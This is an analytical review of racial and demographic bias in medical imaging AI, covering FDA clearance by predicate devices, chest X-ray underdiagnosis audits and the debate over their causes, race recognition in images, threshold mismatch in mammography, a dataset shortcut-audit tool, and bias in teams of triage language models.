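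The surveys mainly provide evidence about two of the four ways a flaw gets through: nobody tested the subgroup, or the test was too small. They can't show whether a developer saw a poor result and left it out of the summary, though the FDA's reviewers, who see the application, might know. The surveys also reveal little about flaws that arise in use, but the number of study sites suggests that testing could miss them. Where manufacturers reported that number, the median was four, which leaves out most of the scanners and patient populations that a widely sold product will be used with.

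### How a gap passes from one device to the next

The older device in a 510(k) comparison is called the predicate. Suppose Product X reaches the market with an overall sensitivity of 92.5%, and nobody has noticed that it catches only 70% of the sick patients in Group B. The maker of Product Y uses X as its predicate and shows that its software also reaches 92.5%. The maker of Product Z then uses Y as its predicate. Products Y and Z could both have the same weakness in Group B, even if every comparison of overall sensitivity was accurate.

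Lin and colleagues also warn that small added risks may accumulate over generations of devices. If each new device were allowed to perform two percentage points worse than the one it was compared with, the fifth successor could be ten points worse than the original.

Almarie and colleagues traced the predicates of the 510(k) devices from 2024 and identified 141 different ones, of which 137 had themselves come through the 510(k) route. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years, so a new device can soon become a predicate itself. Fifty of the predicates were not on the FDA's AI list, and the evidence that supported those older products is unlikely to show how well a trained model works for different groups. According to Windecker and colleagues, even a device that its maker has voluntarily recalled can serve as a predicate.

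A manufacturer that claims equivalence to an earlier product still has to test its own, however. Carey reports that many of the radiology applications the FDA put on hold, partly over performance testing, came from manufacturers that already had an authorisation for similar software. A reviewer who asks for results by race can stop a weakness from passing to the next product at any point. None of these surveys followed a particular weakness from one product to its successors, so how often weaknesses are passed on is unknown.

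### How much evidence clearance should require

The argument for the current route, or a lighter one, is largely about speed. In 2024 the median 510(k) review took 151 days, compared with 372 for the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device without a predicate. Waiting seven more months can harm patients if the software catches cancers that doctors miss. In the petition that the FDA rejected in April 2026, Harrison.ai called the American process burdensome and ill-suited to fast-changing AI. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports that the company also said manufacturers often offer fewer functions in the United States as a result.

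The FDA puts most AI devices in its moderate-risk class, and a large randomised trial would be excessive for software that only measures an organ or sharpens an image. Such trials are also expensive, and Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the trials bring a company little immediate return. Investors reward clearance, and insurers may pay for a cleared device even if it has no data on patient outcomes.

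These critics see that as a reason to change the rules. They point out that a new drug normally has to succeed in large trials before it goes on sale, and they want evidence standards for AI devices that rise in stages. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected to Harrison.ai's petition, arguing that prospective trials of AI devices are still relatively scarce and that the exemption would have admitted entirely new products without review.

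The American College of Radiology feared that lighter FDA review would shift the work of checking products to hospitals, which receive no dedicated payment for it, and that small practices would have to trust the manufacturer. If the FDA granted the exemption, the College wanted a public information sheet for each product and a national registry to track performance by patient subgroup.

Much of this dispute conflates trials of patient outcomes with measurements of sensitivity by race, which cost far less. A trial may need to follow thousands of people for years, and would usually still be too small to compare racial groups. Measuring sensitivity by race takes a few hundred archived cases per group. The cost of trials is a good reason not to require one for every device, but a poor reason to exempt manufacturers from measuring sensitivity by race and publishing the results, along with the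 number of sick patients in each group.

Sending more devices through the stricter existing routes might not lead manufacturers to report more bias assessments. Lin and colleagues found that manufacturers reported a safety assessment for 11 of 20 De Novo devices, compared with 182 of 668 that took the 510(k) route. They found no association between route and bias assessments, but with so few De Novo devices they could easily have missed one.

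The FDA's recommendation to report results by race is not binding, and the agency has changed how it describes its review. When its list of AI-enabled devices had 950 entries, the accompanying text mentioned "an evaluation of appropriate study diversity", according to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. A later version refers to "study appropriateness" instead. Hospitals can no longer take the page as assurance that reviewers looked at who was in the study, though the edit does not prove that reviewers now ask for less.

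## Audits of research models for racial bias in medical images

Manufacturers publish few results by race, so outside researchers have mostly studied models they could train or download. They test these models on public collections of X-rays, and no patient's care depends on the results. Such an audit can show that a common way of building a model leads to unequal errors, but not that a particular product on sale has the same flaw.

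### The 2021 chest X-ray audit

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the best known of these audits, examined how often models classify sick patients as healthy. The same group's *CheXclusion* (2020) found that such models detected disease best in white patients and worst in Hispanic patients.

The team used three public collections with a total of 707,626 images: MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston; CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital; and ChestX-ray14, from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The team trained a standard image-recognition network on each collection and on all three combined. They trained each model five times with different random starting values and averaged the results.

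Each model scored an image for a list of diseases and for "no finding", a label meaning that the image shows none of them. The audit concentrated on this label. Its false positive rate is the underdiagnosis rate, the share of sick patients whom the model calls healthy. The opposite error, calling a healthy patient sick, is overdiagnosis. The researchers used the same threshold for every patient group.

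In MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis rates were higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Belonging to two of these groups often raised the rate further. The model missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

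Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis, meaning that the model erred mainly towards calling these patients healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence against the simplest innocent explanation, that the model was just less accurate for these groups. If the model had made more random mistakes about Black patients, for example, it would have called more of the sick ones healthy and more of the healthy ones sick.

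Another measure in the same audit reversed the ranking for sex and age. A "no finding" result was more likely to be wrong for men than for women, and for older patients than for younger ones. The invented figures below show how both rankings can be true.

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 400 | 800 |
| Of these, called healthy | 120 | 160 |
| Healthy patients | 600 | 200 |
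| Of these, called healthy | 540 | 160 |
| Underdiagnosis rate | 30% | 20% |
| Share of "no finding" results that are wrong | 18% | 50% |

Sick young patients are more likely to be missed than sick older ones. But because most young patients are healthy, a "no finding" result is more likely to be correct for them. The researchers prioritized the underdiagnosis rate because they were considering triage, where software decides who sees a doctor first and a missed patient goes to the back of the queue.

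### Limits of the data

The finding about race comes from one hospital. Of the three collections, only MIMIC-CXR had data on patients' race, and only for those who had been in intensive care, which left out about 100,000 images. Where race was known, 68% of the images were of white patients, 19% of Black patients, 6% of Hispanic patients and 3% of Asian patients.

The findings on sex and age had wider support, but they did not hold in every dataset. In the NIH data, men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates. Patients over 80 supplied only about 1% of those images, so chance may explain part of their high rate. The NIH hospital also admits patients because they have an illness it is studying, and the dataset's labels cover a different set of diseases. In CheXpert, women's rates were only slightly higher than men's, according to the supplement to an earlier version of the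 paper, *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*.

The audit's confidence intervals are also too narrow. The team calculated them from the five training runs, all tested on the same patients, so they measure how much the result varies with the random starting values but not how much it would vary with a different sample of patients.

Computer programs labeled the hundreds of thousands of X-rays by extracting diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the audit, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) had a radiologist check 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the program had marked "no finding". The program was right about 64.1% of them. Its accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for patients over 80.

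That is some reassurance about race, but less than it seems, because the underdiagnosis rate depends on the patients the program labelled sick, and the radiologist checked only those labelled healthy. The radiologist also read the reports without seeing the images, so the check could not reveal a disease that the original doctor had missed.

### The dispute over the cause

In 2022, *Nature Medicine*, which had published the audit, printed two letters criticizing it. In *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) objected that patient groups differ in other ways, and that researchers must account for these differences before attributing a gap to group membership. For example, if a hospital's Black patients are younger than its white patients and the model misses more disease in younger patients, a racial gap will appear even if the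 model misses disease equally often in Black and white patients of the same age.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, focused on the use of one threshold for all patients. In CheXpert, 7% of images of white women over 40 are labeled "no finding", compared with 21% of images of Black women under 40. A model trained on such data will tend to give higher "no finding" scores to images that look like those of young Black women. With a shared threshold, it will then classify more of these women as healthy, including more who are sick. Underdiagnosis rises and overdiagnosis falls, the pattern interpreted in the audit as selective bias.

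The letter's other argument is about biased labels. Suppose that 100 Black patients have a disease and their doctors miss it in ten, whose reports and labels then read "no finding". A model that has learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes appears to make no errors, while a model that detects disease in all 100 appears to make ten. The audit drew its training and test images at random from the same collections, so both contain whatever mistakes the doctors made. Bernhardt and colleagues concluded that such a test cannot establish whether a model is biased, and they were careful not to call the models fair.

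This second argument is correct about what the test can measure, but it does not explain the audit's result. The better model's ten apparent errors would count as overdiagnosis of Black patients, but the audit found less overdiagnosis in the under-served groups. If doctors did overlook more disease in Black patients, the audit may have underestimated the gap, because it did not count sick patients whom both the doctor and the model missed.

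Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both letters in the journal. In their original paper, they had already acknowledged that the labels could contain doctors' biases and that disease was more common in some groups than in others. But they argued that equal underdiagnosis rates were still desirable, since a sick patient who is sent home because of the software is worse off whatever the statistical reason.

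The two sides were partly answering different questions. The higher miss rate matters to a hospital deciding whether to use a model for triage, even if prevalence explains all of it. An engineer trying to repair the model needs to know the cause, because changing a threshold is easy but correcting biased labels requires experts to relabel the images.

### What later tests confirmed

Zhang and colleagues trained new models on the same Boston data and again found that, at a fixed threshold, the models missed more disease in Black patients than in white patients. They found no significant difference between the two groups in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, or in calibration, which measures how well its scores match outcomes. For example, if a well-calibrated model gives each patient in a group a 70% chance of "no finding", 70% of them have no finding.

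They also compared the scores with deaths in hospital, which don't depend on a radiologist's report. If the model had learned to miss serious illness in Black patients, those with reassuring scores should have died more often than other patients with similar scores. At a given score, death rates didn't clearly differ by ethnicity, except that they were higher for patients recorded as "Other". This is indirect evidence, because people die in hospital of many things that a chest X-ray doesn't show.

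The largest test so far supports the critics' account of where the gap arises. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues built 117 chest X-ray models from nine publicly available image-processing networks, each to detect one of 13 findings, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. They set each model's threshold to catch 80% of cases in a validation set, and compared racial groups within the Boston and Stanford data separately.

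None of the 117 models showed a significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital. But the rate of false alarms, where a model reports a finding that the patient does not have, differed significantly by race in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. In the median model in Boston, the racial group with the most false alarms had 12 more per 100 images than the group with the fewest. At Stanford, the difference was 6 per 100.

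Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed cases. Among Boston patients under 40, the median false alarm rate was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for white patients, but the models detected a median of 50% of cases in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients. This happens when one group's scores are lower overall and the same threshold is used for everyone.

The evidence about missed cases is weaker than the evidence about false alarms. No racial difference in sensitivity was significant within either hospital, perhaps because far fewer images show a given finding than lack it. The study also does not prove that the models rank images equally well in all groups. In Boston, the median AUC gap was 0.06, but a gap in the typical model had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, even before correction for the number of models tested.

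Lotfinia and colleagues also describe how Sutariya and Petersen repeated the 2021 audit more closely, testing one model on the "no finding" label in MIMIC-CXR with a single X-ray per patient. Underdiagnosis still differed significantly between racial groups, but AUC did not. Using one image per patient matters because several X-rays of the same person are not independent evidence. When Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled patients' recorded race at random, a test that treated every image as independent still found a racial difference in false alarms 52% of the time, compared with the expected 5% for a test that accounted for repeated images.

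Age does not fully explain the disparities either. Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients within the same hospital, age band and X-ray view, and the racial gap in false alarms remained significant in 88 of the 117 models. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) goes too far in saying that the disparities tend to disappear once researchers control for age, sex and the mix of diseases. However, Lotfinia and colleagues did not control for the mix of other diseases, which could account for some of the remaining gap.

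The main observation from 2021 still holds. With one threshold for everyone, a typical model misses disease more often in some racial groups than in others. The stronger claim, that models amplify doctors' own bias, remains unproven because the labels come from the doctors' reports.

### Whether a different threshold would fix it

If the ranking is equally good in every group, a developer could in principle remove the gap in missed cases by giving each group its own threshold. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining thresholds before retraining a model, though they did not test this remedy.

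In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues described the difficulties of setting separate thresholds by race. The software would need to know each patient's race, which is partly a social category that people report inconsistently. Each added attribute multiplies the number of thresholds, and small groups have too few patients to set one reliably. Equalising missed cases can also create a gap in false alarms. Lotter avoided some of these problems by setting separate thresholds for different X-ray views, because a hospital always knows from which side it took the image. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, this reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis.

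Retraining has worked less well. Zhang and colleagues tried nine training methods, including several designed to equalise error rates between groups. Those methods could close the gap, but only by making the model worse for every group. None of the nine did better for the worst-off group than training the model on equal numbers of images from each group.

### Foundation models

The models in the 2021 audit learned from images with disease labels. Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. If a foundation model is biased, every system built on it may be biased too.

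In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) audited a foundation model that its developers had trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Outsiders could not inspect the model, but they could submit images through an online interface and receive a numerical description of each one. Using CheXpert images, the team trained three simple disease detectors on these descriptions and compared them with a conventional model.

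In this study, Glocker and Jones addressed part of the objection from the letter they had co-written about dataset bias. The team resampled the test images so that racial groups had the same age distribution and disease prevalence. It then set each model's threshold to produce false positives in 20% of patients overall, and scored each group by sensitivity minus false positive rate.

Gaps remained for fluid around the lungs, where the detectors built on the foundation model scored 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than their average across groups, and for "no finding", where they scored 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women. These are relative reductions, so an 11% drop would lower a score of 0.60 to about 0.53. The conventional model had smaller gaps and performed better overall. AUCs showed a similar pattern, which suggests that a new threshold would not have been enough to remove the gaps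 in this case. Lotfinia and colleagues found no such gap in AUC, but they tested other foundation models, and a bias in one model may not appear in another.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, studied models that learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without disease labels. To test for pneumonia, the user supplies the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and the model calculates which matches the image better. These models may still learn the biases found in labels, because the reports come from the same doctors.

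The team mainly tested the model CheXzero on five collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. In the Boston data, it underdiagnosed women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients more often than other patients, much as the older models had. Among women, the underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. A second vision-language model gave similar results.

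The study adds a comparison with three radiologists, who had read the same 666 CheXpert images as the model. A separate expert reading supplied the correct answers. On three conditions, including fluid around the lungs, CheXzero matched or beat the radiologists overall, with AUCs between 0.917 and 0.938. But its miss rates differed more between men and women, older and younger patients, and Black and white patients than the radiologists' did on average. If the gaps arose only because some groups' X-rays were harder to read, the radiologists should have had similar ones.

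A test set of 666 images is very small for measuring racial bias. Black patients account for about 5% of CheXpert, so a test set with the same mix would include about 36 images of Black patients, and fewer still with any given condition. The paper reports probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶ that the larger gaps arose by chance. Probabilities that small seem to come from treating 1,000 resamples of the same images as separate observations, and they are weak evidence of how the comparison would turn out with other patients. The finding that CheXzero is more biased than radiologists is therefore plausible for race but needs a much larger test.

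The objection about prevalence applies here too, as Yang and colleagues found significant differences in disease rates between the groups. In the Boston data, CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional model of about the same accuracy, but the conventional model generally had smaller gaps on the other four collections. A developer who chose the model that was fairer on Boston's images might therefore have chosen the less fair one for a hospital in Spain.

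### How few measurements there are

*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a systematic review by Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues published in August 2026, searched five databases and included 27 studies. Few of them measured such disparities, so the total could make the evidence seem more extensive than it is. One study concerns waiting times in children's emergency departments, another the early detection of sepsis, and another whether Black and Hispanic men get prostate scans. Several are general reviews of AI in radiology.

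Judging by the review's table, only about four of the 27 studies appear to have compared an imaging system's accuracy between racial groups, or between other patient subgroups that might include racial groups. They cover chest X-rays (two studies, including the 2021 audit), glaucoma and breast ultrasound. The review cites the ultrasound study in support of "substantial differences" between groups, although that study's title begins "Validating racial and ethnic non-bias".

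The selection rules also contradict each other. Narrative reviews are eligible in one paragraph and excluded in another. The exclusion list covers studies of children, of AI outside imaging and of tools without FDA clearance, but the 27 included studies contain all three kinds. Ojukwu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence extends beyond cleared radiology tools, and that it was too varied and too thinly reported to combine into an overall estimate. The review is better evidence that measurements are scarce than that 27 studies confirmed a bias.

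Lotfinia and colleagues faced the same shortage. Of the 22 studies they collected that reported a model's performance by patient group, only nine gave enough numbers to test whether the differences exceeded chance. In those nine, 36 of 49 differences in sensitivity or false positive rate were statistically significant. Of 34 differences in AUC, one was significant under the usual method and none under a stricter one. These figures cover sex and age as well as race, so they don't count racial gaps alone, but they suggest that the distinction between ranking and threshold holds beyond a few chest X-ray models.

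### What developers could have checked

Researchers found these biases without needing access to a hospital, patients or a released product. The 2021 team used a standard network and images that hospitals had already collected, and looked up the patients' race in linked records. The models' AUCs were close to the best then published and showed nothing wrong, so the team also had to count the errors separately for each group.

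The samples were also large enough for such a check. The test data that Lotfinia and colleagues used included 1,567 Black patients from Boston and 515 from Stanford. Some were not sick, and rarer conditions would still have too few cases, but "no finding" covers every disease at once, and most patients in these collections have at least one.

The most likely reason the flaw was found late is that nobody tested for it. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues called for checks on underdiagnosis both before regulators approve a product and after deployment. A company can check for racial gaps in underdiagnosis only if its data include patients' race. The NIH, Spanish and Vietnamese collections do not, so a developer that tested only on those could not have measured any racial gap.

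## Experiments on where the bias comes from

An audit can measure a racial gap without revealing its cause. To find the cause, researchers change one thing, such as the training images, the labels or the threshold, and check whether the gap changes too. Some causes lie in data the developer already has, while others depend on the patients and machines at the hospital that buys the software.

### Too few images of a group

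A model may do badly on Black patients because its training data contain too few of them. Training data do come from a narrow range of places. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* cites a review of AI papers from 2015 to 2019 in which most imaging data came from California, Massachusetts and New York, and 34 states contributed none.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-ray collection, varying the diagnosis, the patient characteristic, the training method and the technical settings. To correct for small groups, one method gave more weight to their images, which narrowed the gaps in some cases.

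The largest gaps were between age groups, and a shortage of images cannot explain them. Ordinary models' error rates differed by up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, although the two groups accounted for similar shares of the images (13.8% and 15.1%).

### Labels that repeat doctors' mistakes

If doctors overlook a disease, the image gets the wrong label. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, show how much the choice of label can matter. They ran three AI systems on archived Swedish mammograms, counted an image as showing cancer if the woman was diagnosed within a set time after it was taken, and varied that time.

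The radiologists who originally read the images had a sensitivity of 93% with a limit of 12 months, 73% with 24 months, 54% with 36 months, and 33% with 48 months. The images and the radiologists' decisions were the same each time. A cancer that radiologists miss often goes undiagnosed until a later screening, so under a short limit the image counts as healthy and the miss isn't counted. The radiologists clearly outperformed all three AI systems at 12 months, but at 36 months the systems did about as well.

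The study did not compare racial groups. The standard example of a racially biased label comes from outside imaging. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* describes a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that used healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare need and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. Such a label can be biased even if every cost in the data is correct.

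Biased labels also make other causes harder to study. Researchers often adjust for how common a disease is in each group, but *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) warns that recorded rates of chronic lung disease by race are probably inaccurate because screening and diagnosis are unequal.

### How the X-ray was taken

For a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front. If the patient is too ill to stand, staff often use a portable machine, and the beam passes from front to back. The beam's direction is therefore related to how sick the patient is. In the Boston collection, 60.5% of frontal X-rays were taken with portable machines, according to *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*.

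The direction of the X-ray also varies with race. In the data behind *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, 75.9% of white patients' X-rays were front-to-back, compared with 68.9% of Black patients' and 66.1% of Hispanic patients'. A model that treats this view as a sign of illness will tend to give white patients higher disease scores and more often call sick Black and Hispanic patients healthy.

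The way the images were taken is probably one of the causes of underdiagnosis bias, since correcting for it reduced that bias in Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024).

The view alone can't explain a large gap, though. Suppose a model detects 80% of disease on front-to-back images and 60% on the others. If sick patients had the mix of views given above, the model would detect disease in 75.2% of the white patients and 73.8% of the Black patients, a gap of only 1.4 points. Other settings, such as exposure, may add to the gap. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age whose images had the same view, they still found a racial gap in false alarms in most of their models.

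### Models that recognise race

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models that appeared to detect pneumonia or COVID-19 but had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. A model could also use race as a shortcut if it could recognise race from an image, which radiologists had generally thought almost impossible.

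*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that standard models can be trained to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The study used nine collections of images, three of which contained chest X-rays of about 209,000 patients in total. For recognising Black patients on chest X-rays, the AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99, and it was about 0.96 or above on images from other hospitals. The AUC was 0.92 for neck X-rays, 0.91 for hand X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms.

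The team then tested possible explanations, partly by trying to predict race without the image.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Breast density | Predict race from density and age | 0.61 |
| Different diseases | Predict race from diagnoses alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| All of these together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body build | 0.64–0.65 |
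| Denser bones | Remove the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94–0.96 |
| Different diseases | Use only X-rays labelled "no finding" | 0.94 |
| Different diseases | Train on groups with the same mix of diseases | 0.75 |

Models trained on images from a single hospital site or a single type of machine could also recognise race. In most cases one ninth of the image was enough. Some models succeeded on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

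Gichoya and colleagues concluded that none of the proxies they tested explained the result, and they could not identify what did. The last row of the table fits that conclusion less well, because the AUC fell sharply when the mix of diseases was equal. Equalising the mix may have left fewer training images, which could account for some of the fall. The team also accepted that several weak clues together might partly explain the result.

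Other studies give such clues more weight. In *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) argue that confounders mediate the prediction of race, and *RadDiff* (2026) attributes the prediction largely to non-biological confounders. *RadDiff* used software to describe the differences between X-rays that a model confidently classed as coming from white patients and those it confidently classed as coming from Asian patients. This method can show which features accompany a prediction, but the model may have relied on something else.

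### Why recognising race is not the same as using it

Suppose a model reduces each X-ray to two numbers, one for cloudiness in the lungs and one for the shape of the chest. If chest shape differs between racial groups, a second model could predict race from these numbers. But if the first model bases its diagnosis only on cloudiness, racial differences in chest shape don't affect the diagnosis.

Gichoya and colleagues trained models specifically to recognise race and wrote that their work "did not establish new disparities" in performance. They nevertheless suggested that AI models appear to use this ability to produce different health outcomes, but their experiments did not test this.

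Yang and colleagues came closer to testing whether models use race. They froze models trained to detect disease and trained a simple classifier to predict patients' characteristics from the models' internal numbers. Models from which the classifier could predict a characteristic more accurately tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. For race, the correlation was 0.71 when the models were detecting fluid around the lungs. This still doesn't prove that the models used race, because some other difference between the models could have affected both measurements.

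Changing the training is a better test. In one method, a second network is trained to identify the patient's group from the model's internal numbers, and the model is penalised when that network succeeds. This method and another designed to protect the worst-off group could close the gaps between groups in how often disease was missed on the Boston data, with little loss of AUC. This suggests that the original models relied on information tied to patients' groups, though that information could concern something that merely accompanies race or age.

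The fairer models were worse in other ways. For the "no finding" label, models with smaller gaps in missed disease had larger gaps in calibration and lower average precision, a measure of how reliable a model's positive results are. Zhang and colleagues had also found that closing the gap involved a trade-off.

### Whether fairness carries over to another hospital

Yang and colleagues next tested the Boston models on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but their fairness there was much less predictable.

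The team examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. In five of them, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, gaps in Boston were only weakly correlated with gaps elsewhere. The correlation ranged from 0.98 for age gaps in diagnosing fluid around the lungs to −0.50 for gaps by combined sex and race in diagnosing a collapsed lung.

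In another test, a model trained at Stanford called sick men and sick women healthy at almost the same rate on Stanford's own images. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A Boston hospital relying on an accurate audit from Stanford would have missed this gap.

On race, the study could compare only two hospitals, Boston and Stanford, because the other collections do not record it.

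The team also looked for a way to choose a model without data from the new hospital. Choosing the model whose internal numbers contained the least information about patients' characteristics led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. The paper puts the probability that this difference arose by chance at about 10⁻⁹³. The comparison covered only 42 settings, so that figure probably has the same flaw as the tiny probabilities in the CheXzero study, and the advice is less certain than it looks.

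A developer can find some of these failures before release by testing at several hospitals. The FDA does not require such external validation, according to Yang and colleagues. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (2024), Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, advises training models on one's own data when there is enough of it. A hospital that buys a finished product usually can't do that, but it can test the product on its own archived images before using it.

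### A threshold set on the wrong patients

A model can also go wrong if its developer or a hospital sets the threshold on unrepresentative patients. Schurz and colleagues simulated this with their three mammography systems. They used only part of the screening population to set each system's threshold to match the cancer detection rate of two radiologists, then applied that threshold to everyone, or to images from a different manufacturer's machines. The table gives the range of changes across the three systems, compared with a correctly set threshold.

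| Threshold set on | Applied to | Change in cancers detected | Change in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 40–49 | All ages | +19% to +36% | +130% to +232% |
| Women aged 50–69 | All ages | +6% to +7% | +26% to +37% |
| Women aged 70–74 | All ages | −2% to −9% | −11% to −26% |
| GE machines | Philips machines | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |
| Philips machines | GE machines | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |

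If a correctly set system raised 30 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, a threshold based on women in their forties would increase that to between 69 and 100. This is probably because the systems worked less well on younger women than on older ones, so they needed a lower threshold to match radiologists' performance on the younger women. The lower threshold also caught more cancers, but it meant recalling many more healthy women for further tests.

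The problem in the last row is the most dangerous for patients. Two of the three systems would have found about 30% fewer cancers on GE machines because the threshold had been set on Philips images. A hospital that checked only the AUC would not notice the mistake.

None of these simulations varied race, but using the same threshold for different racial groups can cause missed cases in a similar way, as in the chest X-ray audits. A developer can avoid the known mismatches before release by setting thresholds on a representative sample from each type of machine.

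Resetting the threshold can also help a product already on sale. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* tested a commercial tool designed for adults. The tool performed better on children, especially younger ones, after the researchers chose new thresholds for them, though each disease was present in only a few of the children.

### A tool that looks for shortcuts in the data

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA built G-AUDIT, a tool that screens a dataset for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a model on it (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*). It measures two things about each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the image.

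The first is utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about the label. The tool calculates it as mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the label Y from knowing the attribute A:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y|A) is what remains once the attribute is known. Suppose half of a set of skin photographs show cancer, and half include a ruler. If 63% of the photographs with a ruler show cancer, compared with 37% of those without, H(Y) is 1 bit and H(Y|A) is about 0.95, so the utility is about 0.05.

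The second is detectability, or how well a model can predict the attribute from the image. The tool trains a model to predict the attribute and compares the predictions with the recorded values. If the disease changes the image, the model might predict the attribute by first recognising the disease, so the tool trains separate models on the sick and the healthy cases.

An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both values are high. Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion images labelled as malignant or benign.

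| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The size of an image has nothing to do with cancer, but it can reveal which camera or clinic produced it. Models could still detect the original size after the team resized every image to the same dimensions.

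To estimate the possible damage, the researchers trained models on images to which they had added an artificial mark with about the same utility as the real attributes. They then reversed the link between the mark and cancer in the test images, and the models' AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since a new clinic's images would rarely reverse the pattern completely.

*Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the method, which reliably found nearly invisible artefacts in tests involving hundreds of trained models. Real shortcuts can also do serious harm. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a system that associated doctors' skin markings with cancer and produced 40% more false positives when markings were present.

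G-AUDIT can only test attributes recorded in the dataset. If the dataset doesn't label which photographs contain a ruler, the tool can't flag rulers. An expert must also decide whether a flagged attribute is a shortcut or a genuine medical sign.

A low score doesn't mean that a model will be fair, either. Skin colour has a utility of zero here, so it is an unlikely shortcut, but a model could still miss more cancers on dark skin because its training data had few examples. An attribute that seems unrelated to race can also be a proxy for it. In a collection of medical notes that the team audited, clinical specialty was a more likely shortcut than race for two of three tasks, but about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

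### Bias in teams of language models

A system may be unfair as a whole even if its developer has checked each part. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied this in *Disparity Laundering*, using teams of language models that decide how urgently emergency patients need care. The teams worked from written case descriptions, not images, and were research systems that no hospital had deployed.

The researchers took 120 real emergency cases and wrote versions of each that differed only in the patient's stated race. Each team was made up of five copies of one model. The copies first answered separately, then read some of each other's answers over two rounds of debate, and a final step produced the team's decision. The researchers tested five models and four arrangements of which copies could read which answers, and ran each combination three times.

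Before any discussion, changing "White" to "Black" altered a model's triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of cases, usually towards more urgent care. After discussion, the Black version still received more urgent triage on average in 57 of the 60 team runs, and the other three showed no difference. The average gaps were small, from about 0.02 to 0.07 of a level on a five-level scale. The gap would be 0.05, for example, if five in every 100 Black versions were rated one level more urgent and the rest did not change.

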